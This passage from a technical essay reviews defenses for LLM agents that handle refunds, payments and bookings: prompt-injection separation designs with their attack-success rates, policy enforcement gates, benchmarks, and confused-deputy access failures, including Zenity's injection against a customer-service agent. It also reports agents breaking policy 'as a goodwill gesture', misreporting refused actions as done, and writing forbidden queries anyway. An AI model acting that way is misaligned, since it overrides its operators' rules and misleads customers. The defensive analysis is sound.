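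*AgentSys* (2026) reports a similar figure for CaMeL, which completed 29.97% of tasks, with no successful attacks. CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens, about 7.4 times the undefended agent's 0.82 million. AgentSys, the paper's own defense, used four times as many as the undefended agent. The paper ranks the systems by multiplying the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks stopped, which puts CaMeL last of these three, behind the undefended agent. That ranking suits an assistant whose mistakes do little harm, but a bank would be unlikely to prefer an agent that completes more tasks if it also makes payments on strangers' instructions.

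Other designs have less overhead. Kim and colleagues combined usefulness and security in one measure, counting an agent's performance only where it also withstands attacks. Their system raised this measure from 27.84% to 55.67% on AgentDojo, averaged over several models, and no attack succeeded. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tested a defense that also plans in isolation, aimed at malicious text in tool descriptions. When there was no attack, it used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. These systems face different threats and use different models, so the figures can't be used to rank them, but they show that separation need not take seven times as many tokens.

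Garby and colleagues examined which part of CaMeL stops the attacks and which part causes so many tasks to fail. The banking tests pair each of 16 tasks with nine attacks, for 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that the program for the user's task never takes. For instance, if a customer asks for a summary of recent transactions, the program has no step that sends money. Separating the two models is generally enough to defeat these attacks, regardless of the labels.

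In the other 47 combinations, the program already contains an action that the attacker could use, so the policies matter. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with them off. Yet with one model, 138 of 141 of these harder attacks failed even with the policies off, so the policies stopped only a few more attacks on these tests. But the planted instructions were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapts to the system would probably do better.

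An agent can complete more tasks if the company allows exceptions to this separation. In the agent that Garby and colleagues built, the privileged model can mark a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted, but only while writing the program, before any untrusted text can influence it. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

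### When the user asks the system to obey a document

Both attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file, and the agent did what the user asked. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's original evaluation included the same failure, and they consider it a limit of the whole approach. Labels record that the payment details came from the file, but that gives no reason to block the payment, because the user wanted the details to come from there.

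A similar request defeated the separation in another way. With its policies off, CaMeL had to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to one of the available tools. No untrusted text reached the privileged model, but the file's contents still determined the program's actions, and two attacks succeeded.

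An employee who types the details of a forged invoice into a payment form can also send money to the wrong account. The form keeps the account number in the account field but doesn't verify that the account belongs to the supplier. Companies address this by checking the account on the server against a list of known suppliers.

### Short hints for long tasks

A plan made in advance works for tasks with predictable steps, but a programmer fixing a bug has to run the code, see what fails and change course, often dozens of times. Agents that operate a computer have a similar problem, because each screen depends on the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, planning everything beforehand preserved at most 57% of the performance of the larger commercial models.

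Hu and colleagues relax the separation for such work. Their Twin Agent has an Explore Agent, which reads the untrusted text but can't act, and a Safe Agent, which acts but can't read the text. Before each step, the Explore Agent sees what the Safe Agent has done and may send it a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task. Software cuts off or blocks longer hints, and another model checks each hint for signs of injection.

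The hints can be short because both agents already share the history of the task. The Safe Agent doesn't need a summary of the whole bug report, only the next useful fact, such as which function returns the wrong date. Hu and colleagues tested this on 232 real bugs with an attack planted in each report, using GPT-5.2:

| Agent | Bugs fixed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 61.2% | 97.0% |
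| Strict separation, with no messages between the models | 0% | 0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

At this hint length, Twin Agent cost about twice as much per bug as the undefended agent. On AgentDojo it completed 62.9% of the tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent, and 0.1% of the attacks succeeded. It did worse on some tasks, though, and success on the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

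Unlike the typed values of Jacob and colleagues, a hint is free text and can contain an instruction. A Boolean carries one bit, while a 100-character hint written with the 95 characters on a standard keyboard can carry about 657 bits. Hu and colleagues rely on the observation that recent models are hard to mislead with short texts, and their limit is far tighter than that of Salesforce's Description field, which allowed 42,000 characters. The length limit is a hard constraint, but nothing enforces the assumption that nobody can write a harmful 100-character hint, and Hu and colleagues say that their design offers no formal guarantee.

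Hu and colleagues also tested the system against an attacker who knew how it worked and could always make the Explore Agent forward a chosen hint. In 57 of the 232 cases, at least one such hint got past the detector. In 11 of those, or 4.7% of all cases, the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action. The researchers attribute the attacker's 11 successes to chance because none of the attacks worked when they reran each case five times.

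If each bug report had an independent 4.7% chance of causing a harmful change, an attacker who filed 20 would have a 62% chance of causing at least one. A software team that reviews every change before release might accept that risk in return for an agent that fixes as many bugs as before. A shop that pays refunds without review would do better to pass on only whether the courier's note reports damage.

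## The order of steps

Keeping strangers' text away from the refund tool doesn't stop the shop from paying a refund too early or paying it twice. The old page prevented both by fixing the order of steps. Programmers describe such an order as a *state machine*, which lists the states a process can be in and the transitions it permits from each one. The refund page has four states:

```
SIGNED OUT
    |  sign in
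    v
CHOOSING  <-----------+
    |  pick order,    |
    |  reason, payout |  go back
    v                 |
SUMMARY  -------------+
    |  press the button
    v
REFUNDED
```

In each state, the page shows buttons only for the transitions out of that state. No arrow runs from SIGNED OUT to REFUNDED, so a customer can't skip the summary, and none leaves REFUNDED, so nobody gets a second refund for the same order. *Workflow engines* such as Temporal and Apache Airflow enforce the order of steps in longer processes. They record finished steps and start a new one only after its prerequisites are done, but somebody has to define the steps in advance.

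A chat customer might begin with "The jug on last week's blender is cracked, please refund my card." That sentence gives the reason, the purchase and the refund method before the customer has signed in. The software can store these details until it needs them, so customers can give information in any order as long as the system carries out its own steps in the right order.

Problems start when the model also chooses the order of the actions. Suppose it has four tools, which verify the customer, look up the purchase, display the summary and pay the refund. It can call each tool once in 4! = 24 sequences. The page allowed only one of them, and in 18 of the 24 the payment comes before at least one other step. The model can also repeat a step. If the customer asks the next day about "the refund for the blender", the model might mistake the question for a new request and pay again.

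A server-side check can stop both payments if the server keeps the state in the order's record, which outlasts the conversation. When a payment request arrives, the server checks that the customer has signed in, that the summary has appeared and that the shop hasn't already paid. But some procedures include steps that change nothing on the server, such as the first question a support agent asks.

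### Testing whether agents follow procedure

Much of the research on this problem uses τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations from Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents. It succeeds τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues created. One language model acts as the agent and another plays the customer. The agent has tools for reading and changing a database, and its instructions include a written company policy. After most conversations, code compares the database with the correct result.

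The airline domain has 50 tasks, such as changing a flight or refusing a cancellation that the policy forbids. There is also a retail domain, and *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added one for telecom support. There, the customer has a simulated phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through steps such as turning off airplane mode.

The benchmark's measure of reliability is *pass^k*, the probability that an agent solves the same task in all of k trials. If it succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

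C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The score is the average over all tasks. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. With four trials, pass^4 is the share of tasks that the agent solved every time. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task has a pass^1 of 0.90 but a pass^4 of only 0.9⁴ = 0.66. If it always solved nine tasks in ten and always failed the tenth, both would be 0.90. A company needs to know which of these agents it has, because only the second one's failures are predictable.

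In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a pass^1 of 74% in retail, 56% in airline and 34% in telecom. Barres and colleagues also rewrote the telecom policy as more detailed workflows, but this improved results only slightly. Models have since become much better, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) left out telecom because the best score on the public leaderboard was already above 98%.

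These scores can hide mistakes in the order of steps, because an agent can break the required order and still reach the right result. Palumbo and colleagues checked 1,368 retail conversations for two rules that the benchmark doesn't score directly. In 17 conversations, the agent looked up product information before verifying the customer, and 13 of those got full marks. In another three, all of which got full marks, the agent changed the items and then, in a later turn, the delivery address, although changing the items should have locked the order.

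Some of the answer keys were wrong too. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the older benchmark's 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, these include answer keys with flight cancellations that the policy forbids.

How much a company needs to control the whole sequence depends on its procedures. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies the requirements in the three τ²-bench policies. Most concern procedure, such as identifying the customer or asking for confirmation, but only 4.7% of the airline requirements and 3.6% of the retail ones form part of an ordered workflow, compared with 54.0% in telecom. In airline and retail, software can often check whether a step is missing when the agent tries to change a booking or an order. Telecom troubleshooting may involve a long series of questions and instructions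 without changing anything on the company's side.

### One task, with its state shown, told or enforced

Developers can give an agent an accurate record of what it has done and hope that the agent uses it. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested this approach against stronger measures.

In one test, an agent manages a purchasing project with up to 18 steps, such as requesting quotes and selecting a vendor. Some steps can't start until others are finished. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order and changes the plan once. The agent should carry out each requested step exactly once, unless the step is blocked or the user has canceled it. Each project contains traps: two requests that come too early, two repeat requests for finished steps, and a question about a canceled step. The user also gives one genuine order to redo a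 step.

The researchers kept the rules, the model and the projects the same and varied only how the state of the project reached the agent:

- **Transcript:** the agent has only its instructions and the conversation so far.
- **Checklist:** software adds an accurate list of every step's status to each message.
- **Directives:** software works out which step the user means and tells the agent what to do, for example that the step is already done.
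- **Enforcement:** the agent gets the same directives, and an enforcement gate refuses any step that is blocked, canceled or already done.

The agent carries out a step by writing a line with the step's code and the current work order number, so software can score the result by exact comparison. A project counts as a success only if it contains no errors. The table gives the share of successful projects for plans of ten steps, with 128 projects per entry. The numbers in the models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters, and "reasoning" means the model works through the problem in writing before each reply.

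| Agent | Transcript | Checklist | Directives | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

Given only the transcript, the larger model without reasoning still handled 91% of turns correctly. But each project has about 16 scored turns, so most projects had at least one mistake.

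The checklist helped surprisingly little. In one project, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned it again under a new work order. The checklist marked the step as done, and the agent acknowledged this in its reply but then carried out the step again. When it got a directive instead of the checklist, it confirmed the earlier work and did nothing more. An agent that kept its own status list succeeded in 70% of projects, more than one with the accurate checklist, but it also repeated steps it had marked as done.

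The scoring exaggerates some of these differences. The main score counted a step as carried out even if the agent had declined the request but quoted the step's code and work order. Under a second scoring method that allowed such quotations, the checklist result for the larger model without reasoning rose from 0.55 to 0.79. Directives reached 0.90, and their difference from enforcement was no longer statistically significant.

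Reasoning made the agent much better at working out the state for itself, but it didn't make up for a missing rule. The instructions used for the results in the table say that each step happens only once. With reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, completed 16 of 32 projects without that sentence and all 32 with it. The old refund page enforced a similar rule without anyone writing it down, because it had no button for a second refund.

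Thirty-two successes in a row are impressive but still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%. A strong model with clear instructions may well be good enough for a support chatbot that only gives advice. A shop that pays thousands of refunds would still want the server to check for an earlier refund before paying each one, which takes little effort.

### What the gate depends on

An enforcement gate can block a wrong action but can't make the model take the right one. Across ten configurations with the larger model, Zhang and colleagues counted 68 required steps that the agent didn't carry out. In 35 of these cases, the state machine behind the gate had wrongly marked the step as blocked. A language model had compiled that state machine from the user's instructions, and the gate enforced the model's mistakes.

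The system also uses a model to decide which step each request refers to. Almost all matches were correct with the test's standard phrasing, but only about 98% were correct when another model reworded the requests. That small drop lowered the success rate from 1.00 to 0.78 with enforcement and from 0.92 to 0.58 with directives. If the software matches a request to a finished step when it refers to an unfinished one, it sends the agent an instruction not to act, and an agent that follows it skips the work. Forms avoid this problem because the customer clicks on the order itself.

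When an action is refused, the agent's reply can also mislead the customer. With the smaller model, 70 of 86 replies that accompanied refused actions read as though the work was complete. The agent received the refusal only on the next turn. Returning the refusal within the same turn eliminated these false reports.

### Canceling flights when the booking system doesn't check

τ²-bench's airline has the same kind of gap as a shop that relied on its refund page. Its written policy warns the agent twice that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules. A customer may cancel only within 24 hours of booking, after the airline has canceled a flight, with a business-class ticket, or with insurance that covers the reason. The booking system will cancel any reservation the agent asks it to, so the policy document is the only protection.

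Zhang and colleagues had a model turn the policy into 16 rules. Their gate checked each proposed change against these rules and the database. They also tested two weaker versions. One added the current status and the applicable rules to the records the agent looked up. The other returned a forbidden call with a warning, but let it through if the agent sent it again. The table gives the results for Qwen3-235B without reasoning, from 100 conversations per row.

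| How the rules reached the agent | pass^1 | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document only | 0.39 | 26 |
| Status and rules shown with records | 0.52 | 4 |
| One warning, which the agent can override | 0.49 | 8 |
| Gate refuses the change | 0.54 | 0 |

The last three rows differ too little in pass^1 to rank, but the gate was the only version that let no forbidden change through. In one conversation with the overridable warning, the simulated customer said a colleague had promised the cancellation. The agent acknowledged that the reservation didn't qualify but canceled it anyway "as a goodwill gesture".

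The gate also caught a mistake in the order of steps. The policy doesn't allow flight changes on a basic economy ticket, but a customer can upgrade the ticket and then change flights. The gate blocked an agent that tried to change the flights first.

For the newer and smaller Qwen3.6-35B, pass^1 was 0.73 without the gate and 0.755 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only seven of its 200 conversations without the gate contained a violation that the rules could have stopped. Its mistakes were mostly wrong flights, payment details or passenger data in otherwise permitted changes. The gate can't catch these because it checks only the order of steps and the customer's eligibility.

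### When enforcement makes results worse

Enforcement did harm on another benchmark, PM-Bench. The agent goes through a simulated week in 80 steps and has to notice when each of its planned tasks becomes due. The cue may be a phrase in a short story, or a time or message that the agent has to look up. No database records that a task is due, so Zhang and colleagues had a model judge this from the text. The gate then refused any task that this model hadn't recognized as due.

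With the 35B model as both agent and judge, the judge recognized only 37% of the due tasks. The gate blocked about 22 choices per run, about 17 of which were correct. The agent's score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed tasks and false alarms, fell from 0.63 with the transcript to 0.55 with the gate. Showing the agent the list of planned tasks and their cues raised the score to 0.72. The 235B model also scored highest with the list, at 0.77, compared with 0.70 with the gate.

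Zhang and colleagues also tried a gate that refused only finished or canceled tasks, and it scored 0.66 with the 35B model. Enforcement therefore works well when the rule depends on a recorded fact and badly when it depends on an unreliable guess. A shop's records show whether it has already refunded an order, but deciding whether "fine, I suppose" means that the customer accepts the summary takes judgment, and enforcing that judgment with a gate doesn't make it more accurate.

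### FORGE: rules about earlier events

An ordinary check looks at one request and the current database. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, an enforcement gate whose rules can also refer to what happened earlier. It records every message, tool call and result as an event, and links each event to the later ones it may have influenced. Before a tool call runs, FORGE tests it against rules written in Datalog, a database language for if-then statements.

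One of the retail rules requires an agent to look up an order before changing it:

```
Deny(a) :-
    Actions(a),
    IsOrderWriteTool(a),
    not OrderChecked(tool_arg(a, "order_id")).
```

The rule blocks action `a` if it changes an order that no earlier event looked up. For example, if a customer asks to cancel order 4417, the rule blocks the cancellation unless an earlier event looked up that order.

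1. The agent immediately calls the cancellation tool for order 4417.
2. FORGE collects the relevant facts. The call would change an order, its `order_id` is 4417, and the events leading up to it include no lookup of that order.
3. All three conditions hold, so `Deny(a)` follows. FORGE blocks the call and tells the agent what is missing.
4. The agent looks up the order, which adds an event to the graph.
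5. The agent repeats the cancellation. `OrderChecked` is now true, so this rule no longer blocks it, although another rule still could.

Some rules depend on how events are linked as well as when each one happened. In a second example, FORGE stops a coding agent from publishing code until every edit has passed a security scan run after that edit. In one demonstration, the agent had written a query open to SQL injection. FORGE blocked publication. The agent then ran the scan, which found the flaw, and fixed it.

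Palumbo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on τ²-bench, with four trials per task. The table shows the averages without and with FORGE.

| Domain | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 74.7%, 81.5% | 58.0%, 67.3% |
| Retail | 86.3%, 87.4% | 71.9%, 74.6% |

Changes in airline scores varied widely by model. GPT-5.2's pass^4 rose from 34% to 62%, while Gemini's fell from 76% to 68%. Gemini's whole decline came from tasks in which FORGE blocked nothing, so it reflects chance, and other differences of a few points may too. The clearest gains came from tasks in which FORGE blocked at least one call. Average pass^4 on those tasks rose from 6.1% to 51.5% in airline and from 48.6% to 66.7% in retail.

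Across both domains, FORGE denied 246 calls. In 85, the agent had skipped a required lookup, sign-in or confirmation, and in 15 it had tried to change an order that an earlier change had locked. The smaller gain in retail makes sense because the retail tools already block some of the worst errors. Zhang and colleagues found that no model repeated a once-only operation on the same retail order, since the tools don't allow it.

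FORGE adds almost no delay. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the gate and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Blocked agents need extra turns to recover, but average running time rose by less than 7% and the cost of model calls by less than 4%.

Its guarantee depends on accurate facts and on complete mediation, which means that every relevant action goes through the check. Facts about a conversation are the hardest to establish. The airline policy requires the customer to confirm before any change, but FORGE's rule accepts any earlier confirmation in the conversation, about any reservation. A customer's "yes" to an extra bag could therefore count as confirmation of a cancellation.

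### Models that judge or guide

A language model is better than a Datalog rule at recognizing what a customer has agreed to. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) therefore use a second model to check the whole conversation before every tool call that would change something, using the company's policy and a checklist for that tool. The second model either allows the call or blocks it and returns an instruction for what the agent must do first, such as offer travel insurance. Kang and colleagues criticize PCAS, another Datalog monitor by Palumbo's team, for recognizing such steps through keyword lists, which fail when a customer uses other words.

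PolicyGuard raised pass^4 in the airline domain for all three agents tested: from 0.46 to 0.58 for GPT 5.4, from 0.72 to 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.48 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent also refused correctly in all four trials of the 24 tasks that required a refusal. ToolGuard, a competing system whose code checks only the arguments of a call, lowered Sonnet's pass^4 from 0.72 to 0.58 by blocking too many legitimate changes.

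PolicyGuard's results depended on the second model having access to the conversation. In a simpler version without that access, the agent failed all 104 trials that required a change, because the second model could not check whether the customer had agreed. PolicyGuard is still a soft constraint, because a model decides whether to block.

PolicyGuide, by the same researchers, intervenes earlier. A model first compiles the policy into a graph of steps. Before each reply, another model call locates the conversation in the graph and gives the agent the next step. This also covers questions and instructions that a check on actions would miss. With GPT 5.4, pass^4 rose from 0.19 to 0.61 in telecom and from 0.46 to 0.62 in airline, but only from 0.60 to 0.61 in retail.

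That pattern fits the telecom policy, a large share of which is ordered steps. But the telecom gain was measured against a weak baseline. Other systems already score above 98% on a single trial there, so a different model or setup might have closed much of the gap without a guide.

On 40 telecom tasks, putting the graph in the agent's own instructions raised pass^4 only from 0.25 to 0.33, while the external guide raised it to 0.68. On 40 retail tasks, putting the graph in the instructions lowered pass^4 from 0.58 to 0.35. Zhang and colleagues' checklist had much the same weakness, in that the agent had accurate information but didn't reliably use it.

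PolicyGuide can also intercept a change that the workflow doesn't yet allow, but only once per customer message. If the agent ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call, the change goes through. A company could use a guide like this for the conversation and still have the server enforce the few rules that protect money.

### Turning written policy into rules

Most companies write their policies in prose, which must be translated into code before software can enforce them. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) automates this for access rules, which specify who may do what. A model splits a sentence such as "Nurses may read prescriptions but not change them" into two rules. It extracts the person, action and resource from each, then writes code for Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for enforcing rules. Other software compiles and tests the code.

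The developers started with 485 statements that earlier researchers had classified as access rules:

| Stage | Statements left |
|---|---|
| Starting set | 485 |
| Accepted as clear enough to translate | 389 |
| Produced code that compiles | 371 |
| Allowed a request that the test expected them to allow | 305 |

Only 63% of the original statements reached the last row. Of the 371 compiled rules, 367 (98.9%) refused a request that the test expected them to refuse. The rate is high partly because the generated code denies everything it doesn't explicitly allow, so even a badly translated rule refuses most requests. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute the failures in the last row mainly to faulty tests rather than faulty rules.

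Passing the tests is also weak evidence that a rule is correct, because the software derives both the rule and its tests from the same extracted details. If the model extracts "staff" instead of "nurses", both the rule and its test will allow receptionists to open prescriptions, so the test will pass. The developers suggest having separate models or human reviewers write the tests.

Translating the same policy again can also produce different rules. Zhang and colleagues compared the airline rules they used with the 49 changes in the benchmark's correct solutions and found that the rules blocked none of them. A fresh translation of the same policy blocked 10, mostly because it was stricter about basic economy tickets. In production, those stricter rules would refuse about one legitimate change in five. A company can catch this before launch by running new rules against past cases that its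 employees handled correctly.

Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking the translation from policy to rules by confirming that every requirement in the policy has a rule and that every rule has a requirement that justifies it. A mismatch sometimes means that the policy itself is ambiguous, and an experienced employee may have been resolving that ambiguity for years without telling anyone.

*U-Define* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) lets users of a planning assistant write their own rules and mark each one as hard or soft. The system translates the hard rules into temporal logic, a notation for statements about time and order such as "unlock the door before entering", and checks the plan against them before anyone acts on it. Here too, a model does the translating, and if it mistranslates a rule, even a rigorous check will enforce the wrong one.

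### Putting a program back in charge

All these systems let the model choose the next step and then correct its choice. Ordinary code can instead choose the next step and call the model only when a step requires language or judgment. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for this design, using the example of fetching eight web pages, summarizing each and writing a report. A model that chooses the steps may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early. A three-line loop fetches each page once, and the model only has to write the summaries.

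They argue that better models can't fully solve the problem because small errors accumulate. A model that chooses the right next step 99% of the time has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of getting 50 steps right. This assumes the model never notices and corrects its mistakes, but current models often do. A loop in code follows a fixed order, so it doesn't need this correction.

Qi and colleagues report that their design completed 86.8% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, within 15 steps each. The best result they list from the public leaderboard was 80.4%, with up to 100 steps. The systems differ in many ways besides whether code or the model controls the loop, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the code. Qi and colleagues also concede that open-ended work, such as research without fixed stages, may go better with the model in control.

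Plan-then-execute, a pattern that protects agents from injected instructions, also fixes the steps, but the model writes a new plan for each request. Here a developer writes the steps once for all users, much as the designers of older chatbots and web forms did.

Companies that sell chatbot software have also moved in this direction. In Rasa's CALM, the model turns a customer's message into commands, such as starting a refund or filling in an order number, and flows written by developers determine what happens next. Salesforce's Agent Script lets developers combine fixed if-then logic with passages that the model interprets. Both companies say their designs make agents more predictable. That is plausible for the order of steps, because code controls it. But a model still has to interpret the customer's request, and it can start the wrong flow, just as Zhang and colleagues' software sometimes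 matched a request to the wrong step.

For the shop's refunds, the program would keep the four states of the old page. In the CHOOSING state, the model could take the order, the reason and the payout method from the customer's messages, in any sequence, and ask for what is missing. Code would check the three values, display the summary and call the payment tool, which would no longer be in the model's tool schema. The four tools could again be called in only one sequence instead of 24.

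Some customers won't follow even this short script. With the summary on the screen, one might ask whether a replacement jug would arrive sooner than the refund. A developer has to write a path for that question, let the model answer it while the refund waits, or pass the conversation to an employee.

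## Whose records and whose permissions

A refund can go through every step in the right order and still be for someone else's purchase. The old refund page prevented this by listing only the signed-in customer's orders. When a customer signs in, the server starts a *session*. It stores the customer's number and gives the browser a long random code, which the browser sends back with each later request. The server uses the code to find the number and retrieves that customer's orders from the database, so nothing the customer types on the page affects whose orders appear.

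A chatbot can work the same way if the application passes the session on to its tools. But it is easier to give the chatbot a *service account*, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. That account can read every customer's orders, because any customer might start a conversation. If the tool that lists orders also takes the customer's number from the conversation, one mistyped digit can make the database return a stranger's orders, because the service account has permission to read them.

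### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The chatbot is then a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

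According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own license, and no way to specify which one it was using. The debugging code was correct until someone gave the compiler permission to save statistics. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

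Hardy's preferred remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. Customers would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and couldn't pass one they didn't have. The rewritten refund tool comes close to this because the server accepts only order numbers it has listed in the conversation.

Many services still work like Tymshare's compiler. Karp explains on a mailing list of the W3C, the web standards body, that a service that has only its own credential needs permission to read anything any user might specify. That permission is an even bigger risk when the deputy is a language model, which David C considers "inherently confusable".

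### Agents with too much access

In 2025, the security company Zenity tested this risk on a copy of a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Zenity connected its copy to a Salesforce test environment and used prompt injection to make it disclose complete customer records. No real customers were involved. Microsoft has since blocked the injection, but Zenity's cofounder Michael Bargury argues that nobody can fix this kind of weakness for good.

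That may be true of prompt injection, but the agent's access to the records is a separate problem with a known solution. An agent helping one customer seldom needs anyone else's record. If its connection to Salesforce had covered only that customer, the other records would have been safe from any injection.

Agents for employees can have the same problem. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster for the 2026 security conference DEF CON 34, summarizes a month of tests on two agents in everyday use, one for IT and security and one for software developers. The agents carried out requests with service accounts that had broader permissions than the person asking. In Slack threads with several participants, they also disclosed other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. Access to GitHub continued after a user had disconnected it.

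A form has one user at a time, whereas everyone in a Slack thread can read the agent's reply. The software therefore has to check what the person asking may see, and either do the same for the other participants or send the answer privately.

The third case began with a failure to verify who was making a request. ServiceNow makes software that large companies use for tasks such as ordering equipment and reporting IT problems. Its older chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows workflows that developers wrote in advance. When ServiceNow introduced AI agents, it also added connections that let outside programs send requests to them. AppOmni, the security company that discovered the flaw (CVE-2025-12420), found that these connections used the same secret for every ServiceNow customer and accepted an email address as proof of identity, with no password or second factor. As in the Instagram breach, the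 identity check relied on an address that someone had simply supplied.

AppOmni judged the risk from these two mistakes alone to be fairly small. With the older chatbot, an impostor could do little more than send support staff a message in someone else's name. The AI agents made the flaw critical because one of ServiceNow's ready-made agents could create records in any table. Someone posing as an administrator could have used that agent to create a new administrator account.

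ServiceNow fixed the flaw on October 30, 2025, a week after AppOmni reported it, and removed the ready-made agent. CyberScoop gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that ServiceNow found no evidence of exploitation before the fix. Limiting the agent to its user's permissions would not have protected against the flaw, because the system misidentified the user.

### Asking a database in plain language

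Some companies let employees or customers ask a database questions in ordinary words. A web page that lists a customer's orders uses a fixed SQL query, so its programmer had to write the filter that limits results to that customer only once. With an "ask your database" tool, a model writes a new query for each question and may leave the filter out, even if the user isn't trying to see other people's records.

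*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) points out that developers of these tools have focused on correct answers and assumed that the database's permissions would block forbidden queries later. But if the tool connects through a shared service account, those permissions may allow almost any query.

Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested whether a model can apply the permissions itself. They put the user's role and its permitted tables, columns and operations in the prompt, then asked questions about 53 databases. They counted a query as a violation if it used forbidden data or answered a question the model should have refused. GPT-5's violation rate was 2.6% on the easiest set of databases and 17.8% on the hardest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 4.9% and 13.3%, and several smaller models exceeded 60% on the hardest set.

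Newer models would probably do better than the ones tested. Violations became more common as questions required data from more tables. Some models correctly reasoned that the role lacked access, then wrote the forbidden query anyway. In a small additional test with limits on row access, GPT-5 had a violation rate of only 2.2% but wrongly refused in 9.2% of cases.

Fei and Yang want the database to keep enforcing permissions. They also tell the model about the permissions because when the database rejects a forbidden query, the user gets an error, even if a slightly different query would have answered the question within the rules.

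### Two tables and a read-only role

Suppose the shop's database has a table of customers and a table of orders.

| login | email |
|---|---|
| ana | ana@example.com |
| ben | ben@example.com |

| order_id | login | item | price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4417 | ana | blender | 40 |
| 4418 | ana | kettle | 25 |
| 4502 | ben | toaster | 30 |

Ana asks the chatbot how much she has spent. The model writes `SELECT SUM(price) FROM orders`, without a filter to limit the sum to her orders. The query runs through a shared database account, so the answer is $95, which includes Ben's toaster.

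Many databases offer *row-level security*, which attaches the filter to the table instead of the query. In PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, an administrator could set it up like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE shopper;
GRANT SELECT ON customers, orders TO shopper;

ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_details ON customers TO shopper
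    USING (login = current_user);
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders TO shopper
    USING (login = current_user);
```

The first two lines create a read-only role by allowing only `SELECT`. The last two commands limit each user to rows with their own login. When Ana signs in, the application connects through her database account, `ana`, which has this role. The same unfiltered query now returns $65.

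Each table needs its own policy, as the results of three careless queries show:

| Query the model writes | Shared account with full access | Read-only role, policy on orders only | Read-only role, policies on both tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all prices | $95 | $65 | $65 |
| List all email addresses | Ana's and Ben's | Ana's and Ben's | Ana's |
| Delete all orders | Three orders deleted | Refused | Refused |

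According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database applies the policy to each row before any conditions in the user's query, except for functions guaranteed not to leak data. The wording of a question therefore doesn't change which rows the user is allowed to see. If an administrator turns on row-level security but forgets to write a policy, users get no rows.

The protection never applies to superusers, and it normally doesn't apply to the account that owns the table. If a developer connects it through the account that created the tables, the chatbot's queries will return every row, and no error will reveal the mistake.

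Silent filtering can also produce wrong answers. If Ana asks how many orders the shop has received, the query returns two, and the model may present this as the shop's total. The application should tell the model that it can read only Ana's records.

Giving each person a database account is reasonable for 200 employees but awkward for a million shoppers. An application can instead store the customer's number in a setting on a shared connection, but then it has to stop the model's SQL from changing that setting. With Google Cloud's *parameterized secure views*, the application takes the customer's number from the sign-in and passes it to the database separately from the query, which can read only the rows and columns that the view allows for that customer. Google Cloud recommends these views partly because a model may answer a well-intentioned question with too broad a query.

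### Passing on the user's identity

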